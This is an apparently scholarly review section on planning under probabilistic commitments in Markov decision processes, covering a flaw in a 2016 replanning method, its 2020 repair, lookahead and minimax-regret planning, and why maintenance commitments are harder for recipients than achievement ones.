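With a finite horizon and a finite list of models, the provider can reach only finitely many beliefs. These can serve as the states of a new MDP, and the linear program from the previous section then finds the best policy that keeps the promise. No policy that remembers more can do better, because the belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. However, the number of beliefs generally grows exponentially with the horizon. Durfee and Singh counted roughly 10⁸ beliefs for a robot that spends six steps exploring a 3 × 3 grid with three rocks of unknown value.

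If only the rewards are unknown, the provider can instead plan once with the mean reward of each action under the prior:

$$R_{\mu_0}(s,a) = \sum_k \mu_0(k)\, R_k(s,a)$$

This linear program is no larger than one for a single known MDP. The provider keeps its promise by following the resulting policy, since the transitions are the same in every model, but the policy doesn't use what the provider learns.

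A small example shows the difference. A dispatcher sends a robot to a north or a south depot with equal probability. At either depot, the robot can pack a crate that a teammate needs or do its own work. Packing always succeeds but earns no reward. The robot's own work earns a reward of 3 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, independently at each depot, and the robot learns the reward when it arrives. It has promised to pack the crate with probability at least 0.5.

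The mean pay is 2.6. A robot that plans once using this mean packs the crate half the time and earns 1.3 on average. A robot that plans for every belief always packs when the pay is 1, which happens 20% of the time. When the pay is 3, it packs with probability 0.375, which brings its total packing to half the time. It does its own work the other half, only when the pay is 3, and earns 1.5 on average. No policy that keeps the promise can earn more.

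### The flaw in the 2016 method

Durfee and Singh wanted most of the benefit of planning over beliefs without the computation it requires. Their iterative method starts with the mean-reward plan. Whenever the provider learns something about its rewards, it recalculates the means and solves the linear program again. The new plan must match the old one for all earlier steps and reach $\Phi$ with probability at least $p$ from the original start state $s_0$. The provider then takes its next action and repeats the process.

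A provider that follows any one plan in this sequence from the start keeps the promise, but one that switches plans along the way may break it. Suppose the robot arrives at the north depot and sees that the work there is worth 3. The mean for the south depot is still 2.6, so the best new plan is to work if in the north and pack if in the south. The robot had a 50% chance of going south, so this plan would pack the crate with probability 0.5 if followed from the start. But the robot is already in the north, so it works and the crate stays unpacked.

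If the robot arrives in the south and sees that the pay is 3, it makes the opposite plan and again does no packing. It packs only when the pay is 1, so it delivers a probability of 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it promised. It earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, well above the 1.5 that an agent can earn while keeping the promise. This also contradicts a theorem in the same paper that the iterative method never earns more than planning for every belief.

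The paper's formula for the replanning step would be even more permissive, because it includes only the reward from the provider's current state, and the robot would never pack. The linear program that is supposed to implement the formula instead includes the rewards at both depots, which gives 0.2.

In their 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. They write that the earlier constraint generally worked but that a dishonest provider could exploit it in some cases to earn more. They don't say which step of the 2016 proof fails, but the depots make it easy to find. The proof adds up the chances of success over all the plans $\pi$ that the method may end up with:

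$$\sum_{\pi} \Pr(\pi)\, \Pr(s_T \in \Phi \mid s_0, \pi) \ge p$$

The second factor is the chance of success for a provider that follows $\pi$ from the start and could still go to either depot. For the plan "work in the north, pack in the south", that chance is 0.5. But the robot adopts this plan only when it is in the north and sees a pay of 3, and its chance of packing the crate is then 0. The sum is wrong because it treats the choice of plan as independent of where the provider is. This happens even if the robot is honest and follows the method exactly.

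The method causes no harm in this example if the robot hears the same news wherever it goes. If the dispatcher announced the pay at both depots, the robot would make the same plan in the north as in the south and would pack at one of them, which gives 0.5.

The flaw also makes the 2016 experiments harder to interpret. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks and 49 steps, the iterative method ran for 55 seconds and earned 53.58, while the plan with fixed mean rewards ran for 8 seconds and earned 28.00. Some of this gain may come from better use of information and some from a weakened promise, but the rewards alone don't show how much came from each.

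### Keeping the old plan's probability

The repair in the 2020 article is to calculate the probability of success that the provider's current plan still has from its current belief:

$$p_t = \Pr\nolimits_{k \sim \mu_t}(s_T \in \Phi \mid s_t, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

The provider may then adopt any new plan whose probability of success from the same belief is at least $p_t$. In the four-state example, the old plan is certain to reach D from B, so $p_t = 1$ and any new plan adopted in B must also be certain to reach D. The old plan has no chance of reaching D from C, so there $p_t = 0$ and the provider can maximise its own reward. The provider at the door in the previous section promised a probability of 0.9, but if its first try fails, a new plan must succeed with probability at least 0.5.

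A plan with the required probability always exists, because the old plan is one. To see why the promise survives, let $b$ range over the beliefs that the provider may hold when it replans:

$$\sum_b \Pr(b)\, \Pr(s_T \in \Phi \mid b, \pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \sum_b \Pr(b)\, \Pr(s_T \in \Phi \mid b, \pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; p$$

The first inequality holds because the new plan is at least as good as the old one at every belief. The probabilities $\Pr(b)$ are the same under both plans, since the plans differ only in what happens afterwards. The second inequality holds because the middle sum is the old plan's chance of success from the start. The provider can repeat the argument for every later change of plan.

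For the worst-case guarantee, the provider calculates a separate probability $p_t(k)$ for each model that its observations haven't ruled out, and the new plan must match every one of these probabilities. If the first try at the lock fails and the old plan was to try again, the new plan must succeed with probability 0.8 if the lock is loose and 0.5 if it is stiff. The provider can't accept a lower probability in one model in exchange for a higher one in another.

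The new rule can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the robot's mean-reward plan is to toss a coin at either depot to decide whether to pack. When it arrives, it must still pack with probability 0.5, whatever the pay, so it earns only 1.3. It could earn more and still keep its promise by packing more often on badly paid days and less often on well-paid ones, but it would have to plan this before seeing the pay.

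### Looking a few steps ahead

Zhang and colleagues therefore let the provider plan for what it will learn in its first $L$ steps and no further:

$$\pi(a \mid h_t) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid b_t) & t < L \\ \pi(a \mid s_t, b_L) & t \ge L \end{cases}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. Until step $L$, the policy responds to the latest belief. After that, it responds to the current state and the belief the provider held at step $L$, but not to anything the provider learns about the models later. With $L = 0$ the policy ignores learning, and with $L = H$ it covers every belief. The robot at the depots needs only $L = 1$ to earn 1.5, since it sees the pay after its first step.

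The iterative form combines this lookahead with the rule for $p_t$. The provider computes a plan with depth $L$, follows it for $I \le L$ steps, then calculates $p_t$ and plans again from its current belief. Each round extends the lookahead further towards the horizon, so the provider can respond to late information without listing all the beliefs at the start. In the worst-case version, which has no prior, the provider tracks only the set of models still possible.

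These programs are harder to solve if the transitions are unknown, because the provider can't average transition probabilities as it averages rewards. Suppose a lock either opens at every try or never opens, with equal probability. Averaging gives each try a probability of 0.5 and two tries a probability of 0.75, but the true figure is 0.5 however often the provider tries. The program therefore needs a separate occupancy measure $x_k$ for each model. It must also make sure that all of them describe the same policy, since the provider can't act on a model it hasn't identified:

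$$\frac{x_k(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_k(s,a')} = \frac{x_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_j(s,a')} \quad \text{for all } k, j, s, a$$

Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Many solvers can't handle such constraints, and those that can often need a feasible plan to start from.

Zhang and colleagues replace these equations with a binary variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action. At most one action in each state may have $\Delta = 1$, and the constraint $x_k(s,a) \le \Delta(s,a)$ rules out the rest. Each state then has only one permitted action, so all the occupancy measures describe the same policy. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which many solvers can handle, but it allows only deterministic policies, which can earn less reward, as in the door example in the previous section. In the Bayesian version, the restriction applies only after step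 $L$. If only the rewards are unknown, the provider can avoid the restriction by using mean rewards after step $L$.

Any lookahead does at least as well as none, but a larger $L$ can give a worse plan if the models differ in their transitions. If they differ only in their rewards, a larger $L$ never makes the plan worse. An example in the 2020 article proves that an extra step can hurt. The provider passes at random through one of two identical rooms, then reaches a junction. From there it must go up twice or down twice, because a mixed route has an enormous penalty. In the first model, which has probability 0.8, going up twice earns a reward of 1 and going down twice leads to the promised place. In the second model, the directions are reversed and there is no reward. The promised probability of reaching that place is 0.5.

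With $L = 1$, the provider remembers which room it came through, so it can use the room as a coin toss. Going up twice after one room and down twice after the other keeps the promise and earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With the deeper lookahead, $L = 2$, the provider remembers only that it stood at the junction. If it tossed a coin there, it would have forgotten the result by the second turn, and it couldn't tell from its location which way it had turned unless it knew the model. The only safe plan that keeps the promise is then to go down every time, which earns nothing.

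### Minimax regret

The Bayesian provider maximises its expected reward under the prior. Without a prior it has no expected reward, so Zhang and colleagues judge a policy by its regret, the reward it loses against the best promise-keeping policy for the true model. If $U^{\pi}(k)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ in model $k$, the provider solves

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi_c} \max_k \left[ \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} U^{\pi'}(k) - U^{\pi}(k) \right]$$

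The policy with the smallest maximum regret may not be the best for any single model. The provider also cannot find it by choosing the action with the smallest possible loss at each step.

In the paper's Twin-States problem, for example, the provider starts in state A and promises to be there at the end with probability 1. At each step it can move between A and B for no reward, or do one of two tasks in its current state. One task gives a reward of 2 in A and 3 in B. The other gives a fixed but unknown reward, which is 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B.

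With only two steps, a trip to B isn't worthwhile. If the provider does the known task twice, it earns 4, which is 6 less than it could have earned if the unknown task pays 5. If it does the unknown task first and switches when the pay turns out to be 1, it earns 3 instead of 4 in that case and otherwise loses nothing, so its maximum regret is 1. It can reduce this by trying the unknown task with probability 6/7 and otherwise doing the known task twice. Its expected regret is then 6/7 whether the unknown task pays 1 or 5. Randomising helps even though only the provider's own choice is random.

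The mixed-integer program can't find this policy, since it allows only deterministic ones. It can still express the goal by minimising one extra variable $z$, constrained to be at least the regret in each model. Minimising the maximum regret has its own disadvantage, since a model that almost never occurs can determine the plan. A provider with a reliable prior but a cautious recipient could use the worst-case promise as its constraint and still maximise its expected reward.

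### Experiments

The provider can use what it learns in B when the Twin-States problem has more steps. Zhang and colleagues compared their deterministic policies with two simpler methods. The greedy method minimises the worst possible loss at the next step. The other method computes the best policy for each model separately and picks the one with the smallest maximum regret.

| Method | Maximum regret, 3 steps | 7 steps | 13 steps |
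|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| Best single-model policy | 3 | 13 | 31 |
| No lookahead ($L = 0$) | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| $L = 1$ or $2$ | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| $L = 3$ or more | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative, $L = 1$ | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The provider needs three steps to learn everything, doing the unknown task in A, moving to B and doing the unknown task there, so a depth of 3 is enough. With 13 steps, the maximum regret occurs when the unknown tasks pay 1 in A and 0 in B. A provider that knew this would go straight to B, do the known task 11 times and return with 33. A provider that explores first has time to do it only nine times and earns 28. The iterative method achieves the same result with a depth of 1 because it uses each new observation when it replans. Without lookahead, the plan does slightly worse than the greedy method at 13 steps because the greedy method can respond to what it has seen.

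In the same paper's Slippery T-Maze, the transitions are unknown. A robot starts in one of two connected corridors. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a certain cell, but it has promised to be in another cell at step 10 with probability at least 0.6. An unknown number of cells near the start are slippery, and moves from them succeed with probability 0.8. The maximum regret falls and then rises as $L$ grows.

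The reason is similar to the one in the example of the two identical rooms. The robot slips at random, so its position at step $L$ is random. After step $L$, its policy may depend on that position, so the robot may act differently in the same cell on different runs. This gives a deterministic policy some of the advantages of a randomised one, which matter when the robot promises a probability of 0.6 rather than certainty. If $L$ is too small, the robot has learned too little about the floor by step $L$ for its memory to be useful. If $L$ is too large, few steps remain in which it can use this randomness. The iterative method does better at small depths. At large depths it does equally badly, because by the time it replans, the robot is usually in a corridor where it can't learn more about the slippery cells.

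For larger problems, the 2020 article uses RockSample, a standard test in which a rover explores a grid of rocks. Each rock is equally likely to be good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 1 and sampling a bad one loses 1. The rover can check a rock with a sensor that is right 90% of the time in the rock's cell, 70% of the time from the next cell and no better than chance from further away. The rover commits to leaving the grid by the final step with probability 1. With four rocks there are 16 possible models, one for each combination of good and bad.

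| Problem | Method | Expected reward | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid, 2 rocks, 10 steps | $L = 0$ | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| | $L = 4$ | 0.64 | 7.5 |
| | $L = 8$ | 0.90 | 710 |
| | Iterative, $L = 4$, replanning every 4 steps | 0.92 | 18 |
| | Iterative, $L = 3$, replanning every step | 1.01 | 34 |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks, 15 steps | $L = 4$ | 0.90 | 113 |
| | $L = 5$ | out of memory | – |
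| | Iterative, $L = 2$, replanning every 2 steps | 1.31 | 132 |
| | Iterative, $L = 3$, replanning every 3 steps | 1.34 | 634 |

Without lookahead, the rover earns nothing, because a rock of unknown type is worth 0 on average. The best possible rewards are close to 1 on the small grid and 1.5 on the larger one. The iterative method matches the result of an eight-step lookahead on the small grid in about a fortieth of the time, and on the larger grid it earns far more than the deepest single plan that fits in memory.

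These results barely test the new rule for $p_t$, because a rover that promises certainty must keep a probability of 1 in every state it reaches, so $p_t$ never changes. The same is true of Twin-States. The Slippery T-Maze does test the rule, as does a problem in the 2020 article where an agent must detect a change and sound an alarm, with at most a 0.2 probability of a false alarm. Over 50 steps, a single plan with $L = 10$ earned 0.16 in 761 seconds, while the iterative method with $L = 6$ earned 0.31 in 33 seconds when it replanned every three steps. Replanning every six steps earned only 0.13, slightly more than the 0.11 from a single plan of the same depth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning matters here because the agent's belief changes at every step, whereas the rover learns something only when it checks a rock.

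Another experiment in the article compares a probabilistic promise with no promise and with an absolute one. The provider can close a door at the end of a corridor to stop a wind that slows the recipient down. The provider has three equally likely reward functions and learns which is true after one step. With no promise, it considers only its own reward and continues to the door in one case out of three, and the pair earn 13.50. With an absolute promise, it always closes the door, and they earn 15.51. With a promise of probability 0.7, they earn 16.41, because the provider can use what it learns to decide whether to continue or turn back. The size of the advantage depends on the probability promised, since 0.6 and 0.8 give 15.90 and 15.61.

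### A known list of models

All these methods enumerate every state, and the largest RockSample problem has only 4,097 states. They also assume that the true model is on the provider's list. If it isn't, the provider may promise too much, just as it may with a single inaccurate model. Learning doesn't help, because Bayes' rule can only move probability between the models on the list. If each try at the lock really succeeds with probability 0.3, repeated failures will only make the provider almost certain that the lock is the stiff one.

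Recent work in computer science studies the same kind of list under the name "multi-environment MDP" and relaxes some of the other assumptions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) looks for a single strategy that meets a goal with a given probability in every environment, where the goal may extend over an endless run. If that probability must be 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, a deterministic strategy is enough. The mixed-integer program's restriction to deterministic strategies therefore doesn't make a promise of certainty infeasible, though it may still reduce the provider's reward.

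The methods above also assume that the provider sees its own state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) drops this assumption and studies the problem of deciding whether one policy can earn at least a given reward in every environment. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like the short-horizon POMDP with one known model, so having several possible models doesn't put it in a harder complexity class. The paper's algorithm constructs one deterministic policy for each environment and checks whether some random mixture of them earns the required reward in every environment. The provider with two keys needs such a mixture, with one policy for each key and a coin toss at the start to choose between them.

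These papers, like Bordais and Raskin's, treat one objective at a time, whereas a provider has to both keep a promise and earn its own reward. They also still require a finite list of models that includes the true one.

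## Planning around another agent's commitment

Suppose a provider promises that a gate will be open by step 6 with probability at least 0.9. The recipient needs the probability that the gate is open at every step to plan a route, but the promise covers only step 6. The gate may open at any step from 1 to 6, and the provider often can't be more exact because it may still revise its plan. The recipient therefore has to guess the probabilities for the other steps, and a wrong guess may lead it to choose a bad route.

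### The recipient's guess

In the transition-decoupled model, the recipient knows how its own actions work but doesn't know the provider's influence $P_u$. If the gate changes at most once, this influence is a list of numbers $P_u[0], \dots, P_u[H]$, where $P_u[h]$ is the probability that the gate is open at step $h$. The list starts at 0 and never falls for an achievement commitment, and starts at 1 and never rises for a maintenance commitment. Both kinds also require $P_u[T] \ge p$, and any list that meets these conditions is consistent with the commitment.

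The recipient picks one such list, $\hat{P}_u$, and plans as if it were true. Let $M$ be the recipient's MDP with the true influence, $\hat{M}$ the same MDP with the guess, and $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that is optimal in $\hat{M}$. In their 2023 article, Zhang and colleagues measure how bad a guess is by the value that the recipient loses when it follows $\hat{\pi}$ in the real world:

$$\text{loss} = v^*_M - v^{\hat{\pi}}_M$$

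The first term is the most the recipient could expect if it knew the true influence. The second is what it can expect from the plan it has made. The recipient loses nothing if its guess about the influence is wrong but still leads to the right plan.

Sometimes an event happens that the guess ruled out, such as a gate opening early. The recipient's policy has no action for that situation, so Zhang and colleagues let the recipient replan from there.

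Several research groups, including Goldman's, had earlier found that maintenance commitments were harder to coordinate with than achievement commitments. Zhang and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies with the recipient. The provider's linear program is nearly identical for the two kinds, although researchers had assumed that the provider was the cause, because a policy that leaves something alone might be harder to find than one that changes it. Research on social commitments has also treated the two separately. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, gives maintenance commitments their own rules because achievement commitments with a time condition cover fewer real situations.

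### Five ways to fill the gap

Zhang and colleagues compare five strategies for choosing $\hat{P}_u$. Applied to the gate, they are:

| Strategy | Achievement: when the gate opens | Maintenance: when the gate shuts |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest enabled time | At step $T$ with probability $p$ | At step 1 with probability $1-p$ |
| Longest enabled time | At step 1 with probability $p$ | At step $T$ with probability $1-p$ |
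| Constant rate | At each step up to $T$ with probability $p/T$ | At each step up to $T$ with probability $(1-p)/T$ |
| Worst-value timing | With probability $p$, at the single step that makes the recipient's best plan worth least | With probability $1-p$, at the single step that makes the best plan worth least |
| Minimax-regret timing | With probability $p$, at the single step whose plan has the smallest worst-case loss | With probability $1-p$, at the single step whose plan has the smallest worst-case loss |

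Under all five strategies, a gate still shut at $T$ stays shut, and a gate still open at the end of a maintenance promise shuts at step $T+1$.

The shortest enabled time is the cautious guess, which earlier work on achievement commitments used without much analysis. The longest is the optimistic guess. Both take little computation. A constant rate is easy to write down, but the recipient has to plan for a possible change at every step. Worst-value timing requires the recipient to solve its planning problem once for each possible step. Minimax-regret timing also requires it to test each resulting plan against every step at which the gate might actually change.

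### Achievement: surprises can only help

For achievement commitments, the cautious guess has a guarantee. Let $M^+$ be the recipient's MDP with the gate always open and $M^-$ the same MDP with the gate always shut. Zhang and colleagues prove that a recipient that assumes the shortest enabled time satisfies

$$v^*_M - v^{\hat{\pi}}_M \;\le\; v^*_{M^+} - v^*_{M^-}$$

The right-hand side is the largest difference that the gate could make to the recipient.

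The proof assumes that the gate changes at most once and that the recipient never prefers it shut. The recipient's reward in a given place must be at least as high with the gate open as with it shut. Any action in its best plan for a shut gate must have the same effects if the gate is open. A robot that moves only within one room satisfies this condition, since an open door doesn't affect its movements. The condition could fail for a robot that needs the door shut to keep a dog off the bed.

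The recipient can always follow its best plan for a shut gate, whatever the gate does, and earn at least as much as it would if the gate were really shut. In the same way, a recipient with an open gate can copy any plan that works with a less reliable one. This gives

$$v^*_{M^-} \le v^*_M \le v^*_{M^+}$$

Now suppose the recipient has planned for a gate that opens at step $T$, and the gate opens earlier. The recipient can carry on as if the gate were still shut until $T$, so the early opening doesn't hurt it. If a new plan is better, it can switch. Its real value is therefore at least the value it expected when it planned:

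$$v^{\hat{\pi}}_M \ge v^*_{\hat{M}} \ge v^*_{M^-}$$

Since $v^*_M$ is at most $v^*_{M^+}$, the loss can't exceed the bound.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the provider delivers exactly the promised probability and doesn't open the gate after $T$ or keep it open longer than promised. They argue that this is usually realistic, because the provider normally loses reward by helping and has no reason to do more than it must. But the provider at the locked door, if limited to deterministic policies, had to deliver 0.96 to keep a promise of 0.9. The assumption keeps the loss caused by a bad guess about timing separate from the loss caused by not knowing how much help the recipient will get. The achievement bound doesn't depend on this assumption, since an extra chance of an open gate can only help.

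### The corridor

Zhang and colleagues use an example in a corridor to show that the bound can't be tightened. The corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the recipient starts in cell 3. It loses 1 for each step until it reaches either end. A gate stands between cells 0 and 1. If the gate is always open, the recipient walks left and gets −3. If it is always shut, the recipient walks right and gets −6. The bound on the loss is therefore 3.

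The provider promises that the gate will certainly be open by step 6. A recipient that assumes the gate will open as late as possible expects to pass through it after step 6 and reach cell 0 at step 7. The right-hand end is only six steps away, so the recipient goes right.

The gate actually opens at step 2. By then the recipient is in cell 5, four steps from the right-hand end and five from the left, so it keeps going right and gets −6. If it had known when the gate would open, it would have walked left, reached the gate just in time and got −3. The loss is therefore 3, which equals the bound.

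This recipient has gained nothing from the promise, but it has done no worse than it would have with the gate shut throughout. The proof shows that this is the worst possible result for a recipient that uses the cautious guess. If such a recipient decides to wait for the gate, it can expect to do at least as well as it calculated, however early the gate opens.

### Maintenance: when the gate shuts

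For a maintenance commitment, the gate starts open, and under the shortest enabled time it shuts at step 1 with probability $1-p$. This assumption has no such guarantee, although it looks just as cautious.

Suppose the provider promises only a probability barely above 0 that the gate will stay open until step 4. The recipient, again in cell 3, assumes the gate will almost certainly shut at step 1, so it takes one step right to cell 4. But the gate is still open. The recipient's model contains only one branch in which this can happen, and in that branch the gate stays open through step 4 and shuts at step 5. The recipient therefore turns round, because it needs three steps to get back to cell 1 and a fourth to go through the gate, which is just possible by step 5.

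The gate shuts at step 4, as the recipient arrives in cell 1. The right-hand end is eight steps away and only six steps remain, so the recipient never reaches either end and gets about −10. If it had walked left at the start, it would have gone through the gate at step 3 and received −3. Its loss is therefore about 7, more than the bound of 3. Ignoring the promise and walking right would also have been better, giving −6.

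The loss can be many times the bound. With a longer horizon, the same recipient would walk all the way back and arrive after 12 steps, 9 more than it needed. If the corridor has 1,000 cells and the recipient starts in cell 498, the two ends are 498 and 501 steps away, so the gate makes a difference of only 3 steps. A recipient that takes one step right, turns round and finds the gate shut at the last moment walks 1,497 steps, 999 too many. The loss grows with the length of the corridor while the bound stays at 3, and in this sense the loss is unbounded.

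Zhang, Durfee and Singh had already given a version of the argument in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* (2020). Their examples use a 15-cell corridor in which the recipient earns 1 for each step it spends at an end. The bound is 4 in both cases, but the recipient loses 4 in the achievement example and 10 in the maintenance example.

If another agent commits to opening a gate (an achievement commitment), the worst case for the recipient is that the gate opens as late as possible, whatever the recipient plans to do. The recipient can therefore protect itself by planning with a single model that assumes the latest opening. If the other agent commits to keeping a gate open (a maintenance commitment), the worst case is that the gate shuts just before the recipient arrives, after the recipient has spent effort getting there. That moment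 depends on the recipient's plan, so a plan that assumes one closing time may be vulnerable to a different one.

### The other strategies

For achievement commitments, worst-value timing gives the same result as the cautious guess, because the recipient's best plan is worth least when the gate opens as late as possible. It therefore has the same guarantee, although it takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues report that losses under the other three strategies can exceed the bound. In one example, the recipient starts in cell 6, and the left-hand end has an extra reward of 7. The provider promises an open gate by step 4 with probability 0.9. An optimistic recipient expects the gate to open at step 1. It takes a step left and, when the gate is still shut, concludes that the gate will never open. It then walks to the right-hand end and loses 4.7, which is more than the bound of 4.

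For maintenance commitments, every strategy has a counterexample. Given a near-zero promise until step 3, a recipient that assumes the longest enabled time walks straight towards the gate. If the gate shuts at step 2, the recipient is in cell 1 and has eight more steps to walk, for a total of −10. It would have received −6 by going right at once, so it loses 4, which exceeds the bound of 3.

A constant rate spreads the risk more evenly, but it fails too. Suppose the provider promises to keep the gate open until step 7 with probability 0.1. With a constant rate, the gate has only about a 26% chance of shutting in the first two steps, so the recipient goes left. If the provider in fact shuts the gate at step 2 with probability 0.9, the recipient can expect

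$$0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times (-3) = -9.3$$

It would have received −6 by going right, so it loses 3.3, slightly above the bound of 3.

Worst-value timing does badly in an example with a promise of 0.3 until step 7 and an extra reward of 9 at the left-hand end, where the recipient loses about 15, compared with a bound of 12.

The reported examples for minimax-regret timing are harder to explain. In the achievement example, the recipient starts in cell 6 with an extra reward of 7 on the left, and the provider promises with certainty that the gate will be open by step 5. The recipient can't reach the gate before step 5. If it assumes the latest opening time, it walks left and loses nothing, no matter when the gate opens. Minimax-regret timing should therefore choose a plan with a worst-case loss of 0, but Zhang and colleagues report a loss of 5.8. In the maintenance example, which uses the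 near-zero promise until step 4, they report a loss of 8.8. A recipient that assumed the gate would shut at step 2 would walk right and never turn back, and it could lose at most 3. One possible explanation is that the researchers chose the timing without allowing for the recipient replanning after a surprise. If so, the experimental results for this strategy are weak evidence about minimax regret in general.

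A cooperative provider could shut the gate at the worst possible moment, as these examples require, without intending to. Zhang and colleagues show this by constructing a provider that walks along its own corridor towards a cell where it earns a reward. At step $t$, it passes a cell where its presence changes the gate with the required probability. For any single step $t$ up to the promised time, some provider of this kind would change the gate at exactly that step by following its own best policy. This proves that bad timing is possible with an ordinary provider, but it doesn't show how often it would happen.

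### Is a safe strategy possible?

The 2023 article's abstract claims a proof that for maintenance commitments "no such bounds on suboptimality risk are possible". In the text, Zhang and colleagues prove only that each of their five strategies can exceed the bound. They believe that no strategy always stays within it, but write that they can't rule one out. The 2020 paper states more firmly that no cautious model, and so no bound, exists for maintenance.

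However, a recipient can stay within the bound by ignoring the promise, making the best plan for a gate that is always shut, and following it to the end even if the gate stays open. By the same argument that Zhang and colleagues give for $v^*_{M^-} \le v^*_M$, it then earns at least $v^*_{M^-}$, so its loss is at most $v^*_{M^+} - v^*_{M^-}$. In the corridor, it walks right and loses at most 3. Zhang and colleagues didn't have this strategy in mind, because a gate that is always shut contradicts the promise. The strategy also gives up any benefit from the commitment. But it means that the claim in the abstract can't be true of every way a recipient could behave.

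A recipient can also do better than by ignoring the promise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work might search directly for the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, instead of first guessing when the gate will shut. Ignoring the promise is one of the available plans, so the best plan found this way would also stay within the bound.

Planning against the worst case can be very hard. The usual approach, the robust MDP, lets an imaginary opponent choose the transition probabilities from a set. If the opponent can choose separately in each state, the problem is tractable, but the plan may be far too cautious. A promise links the opponent's choices across time, because the total probability that the gate shuts by step $T$ can be at most $1-p$. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that with such links,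 it is generally NP-hard to compute or even approximate a given policy's worst-case performance. Some linked problems are easier. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits the number of states in which the model may be wrong, and one of its two versions remains tractable.

The gate is a particularly easy case because it can shut only once. Let $v_t^{\pi}$ be the expected reward of a plan $\pi$ if the gate shuts at step $t$, and let $v_{T+1}^{\pi}$ be its expected reward if the gate stays open as long as promised. Let $v_t^*$ be the most that a recipient could expect if it knew that the gate would shut at step $t$ with probability $1-p$ and otherwise last until $T$. Then the worst-case loss of the plan is

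$$\max_{1 \le t \le T} \left[ v_t^* - (1-p)\, v_t^{\pi} - p\, v_{T+1}^{\pi} \right]$$

To find a plan's worst-case loss, the recipient needs to check only the cases where the provider puts all the probability of shutting the gate on a single step. If the provider spreads that probability over several steps, a recipient that knows this can do no better than the average of the values $v_t^*$, so its loss can't exceed the largest loss for a single step. The plan's values are linear in its occupancy measure, the same kind of unknown as in the provider's linear program, so the recipient can also use linear programming to find the plan with the smallest worst-case loss.

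In the corridor with the near-zero promise until step 4, the recipient has two sensible plans. If it goes right, it loses 3 whenever the gate stays open until at least step 3, since it could then have gone through. If it goes left and the gate shuts at step 2, it loses 4. It can reduce its worst-case loss by choosing at random. If it goes left with probability 3/7, its expected loss is at most

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 4 = \tfrac{4}{7} \times 3 = \tfrac{12}{7} \approx 1.7$$

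This is well below the bound of 3, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

A stronger promise makes the choice easier. If the provider promises to keep the gate open until step 4 with probability 0.9, the recipient should walk left whatever it believes about the timing. In the worst case, the gate shuts at step 2 with probability 0.1, and the expected value of walking left is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−10) = −3.7, compared with −6 for walking right. The recipient can therefore rely on this promise as safely as on an achievement promise.

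Maintenance commitments are still harder for the recipient to plan around, but the corridor examples don't show that doing so is impossible. For an achievement commitment, the recipient can write down one cautious model and solve an ordinary MDP, but for a maintenance commitment it has to consider its plan together with the worst moment for the gate to shut. This calculation also relies on the gate shutting only once. If several gates can each open and shut more than once, the problem may again be as hard as the general case.

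### When losses are large

Zhang and colleagues tested all five strategies in the ten-cell corridor with a horizon of 20 steps. They varied the promised time and probability, and let the gate change at each possible step up to that time.

For achievement commitments, the cautious guess had the smallest losses, and minimax-regret timing did about as well. The longest enabled time and the constant rate had the largest losses. For maintenance commitments, the shortest enabled time and minimax-regret timing had the largest losses. The longest enabled time had the lowest average loss, but its worst losses were large when the gate was likely to shut. The constant rate had a higher average loss but consistently smaller worst losses, so the best choice depends on whether the recipient cares more about the average or the worst case.

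For both kinds, losses generally grew with the promised time and with the probability that the gate would change. The recipient loses nothing if the gate never changes, or if the promised time is step 1, because it then knows when any change will happen. Promises are most difficult to plan around when the promised time is distant and the gate will almost certainly change before then, because the timing of the change can vary most.

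A more general result connects the loss directly to the size of the error. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, studied recipients that learn to predict the rest of the system from simulations. They proved that the loss is at most

$$2 h^2 |R| \, \max_{t,\, d} \left\lVert I^t(\cdot \mid d) - \hat{I}^t(\cdot \mid d) \right\rVert_1$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $|R|$ is the largest reward or penalty at a single step, and $d$ is the part of the history that helps predict the other agents. $I$ contains the true probabilities of what those agents will do next, and $\hat{I}$ contains the predicted ones. The last factor is the largest total error in any one prediction.

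This bound applies to both achievement and maintenance, but it is useful only if the predictions are nearly right. In the ten-step corridor, the bound is 200 times the error, and the recipient can't lose more than 10, so the bound is useless when the error exceeds 0.05. A recipient that knows only one entry in the list may have a much larger error, for example if it thinks the gate will almost certainly shut at step 1 and the gate stays open. By contrast, the achievement bound in the corridor is 3 however wrong the recipient is about the timing.

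### Promises that agents would choose

The best-known maintenance counterexample uses a promise with a probability near 0, which arguably no recipient would ask for. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested promises that agents would have a reason to choose. They generated 2,500 random provider-recipient pairs for each of four settings. For each pair, they considered the promise that was best for the provider, the one best for the recipient, and the one with the highest total value.

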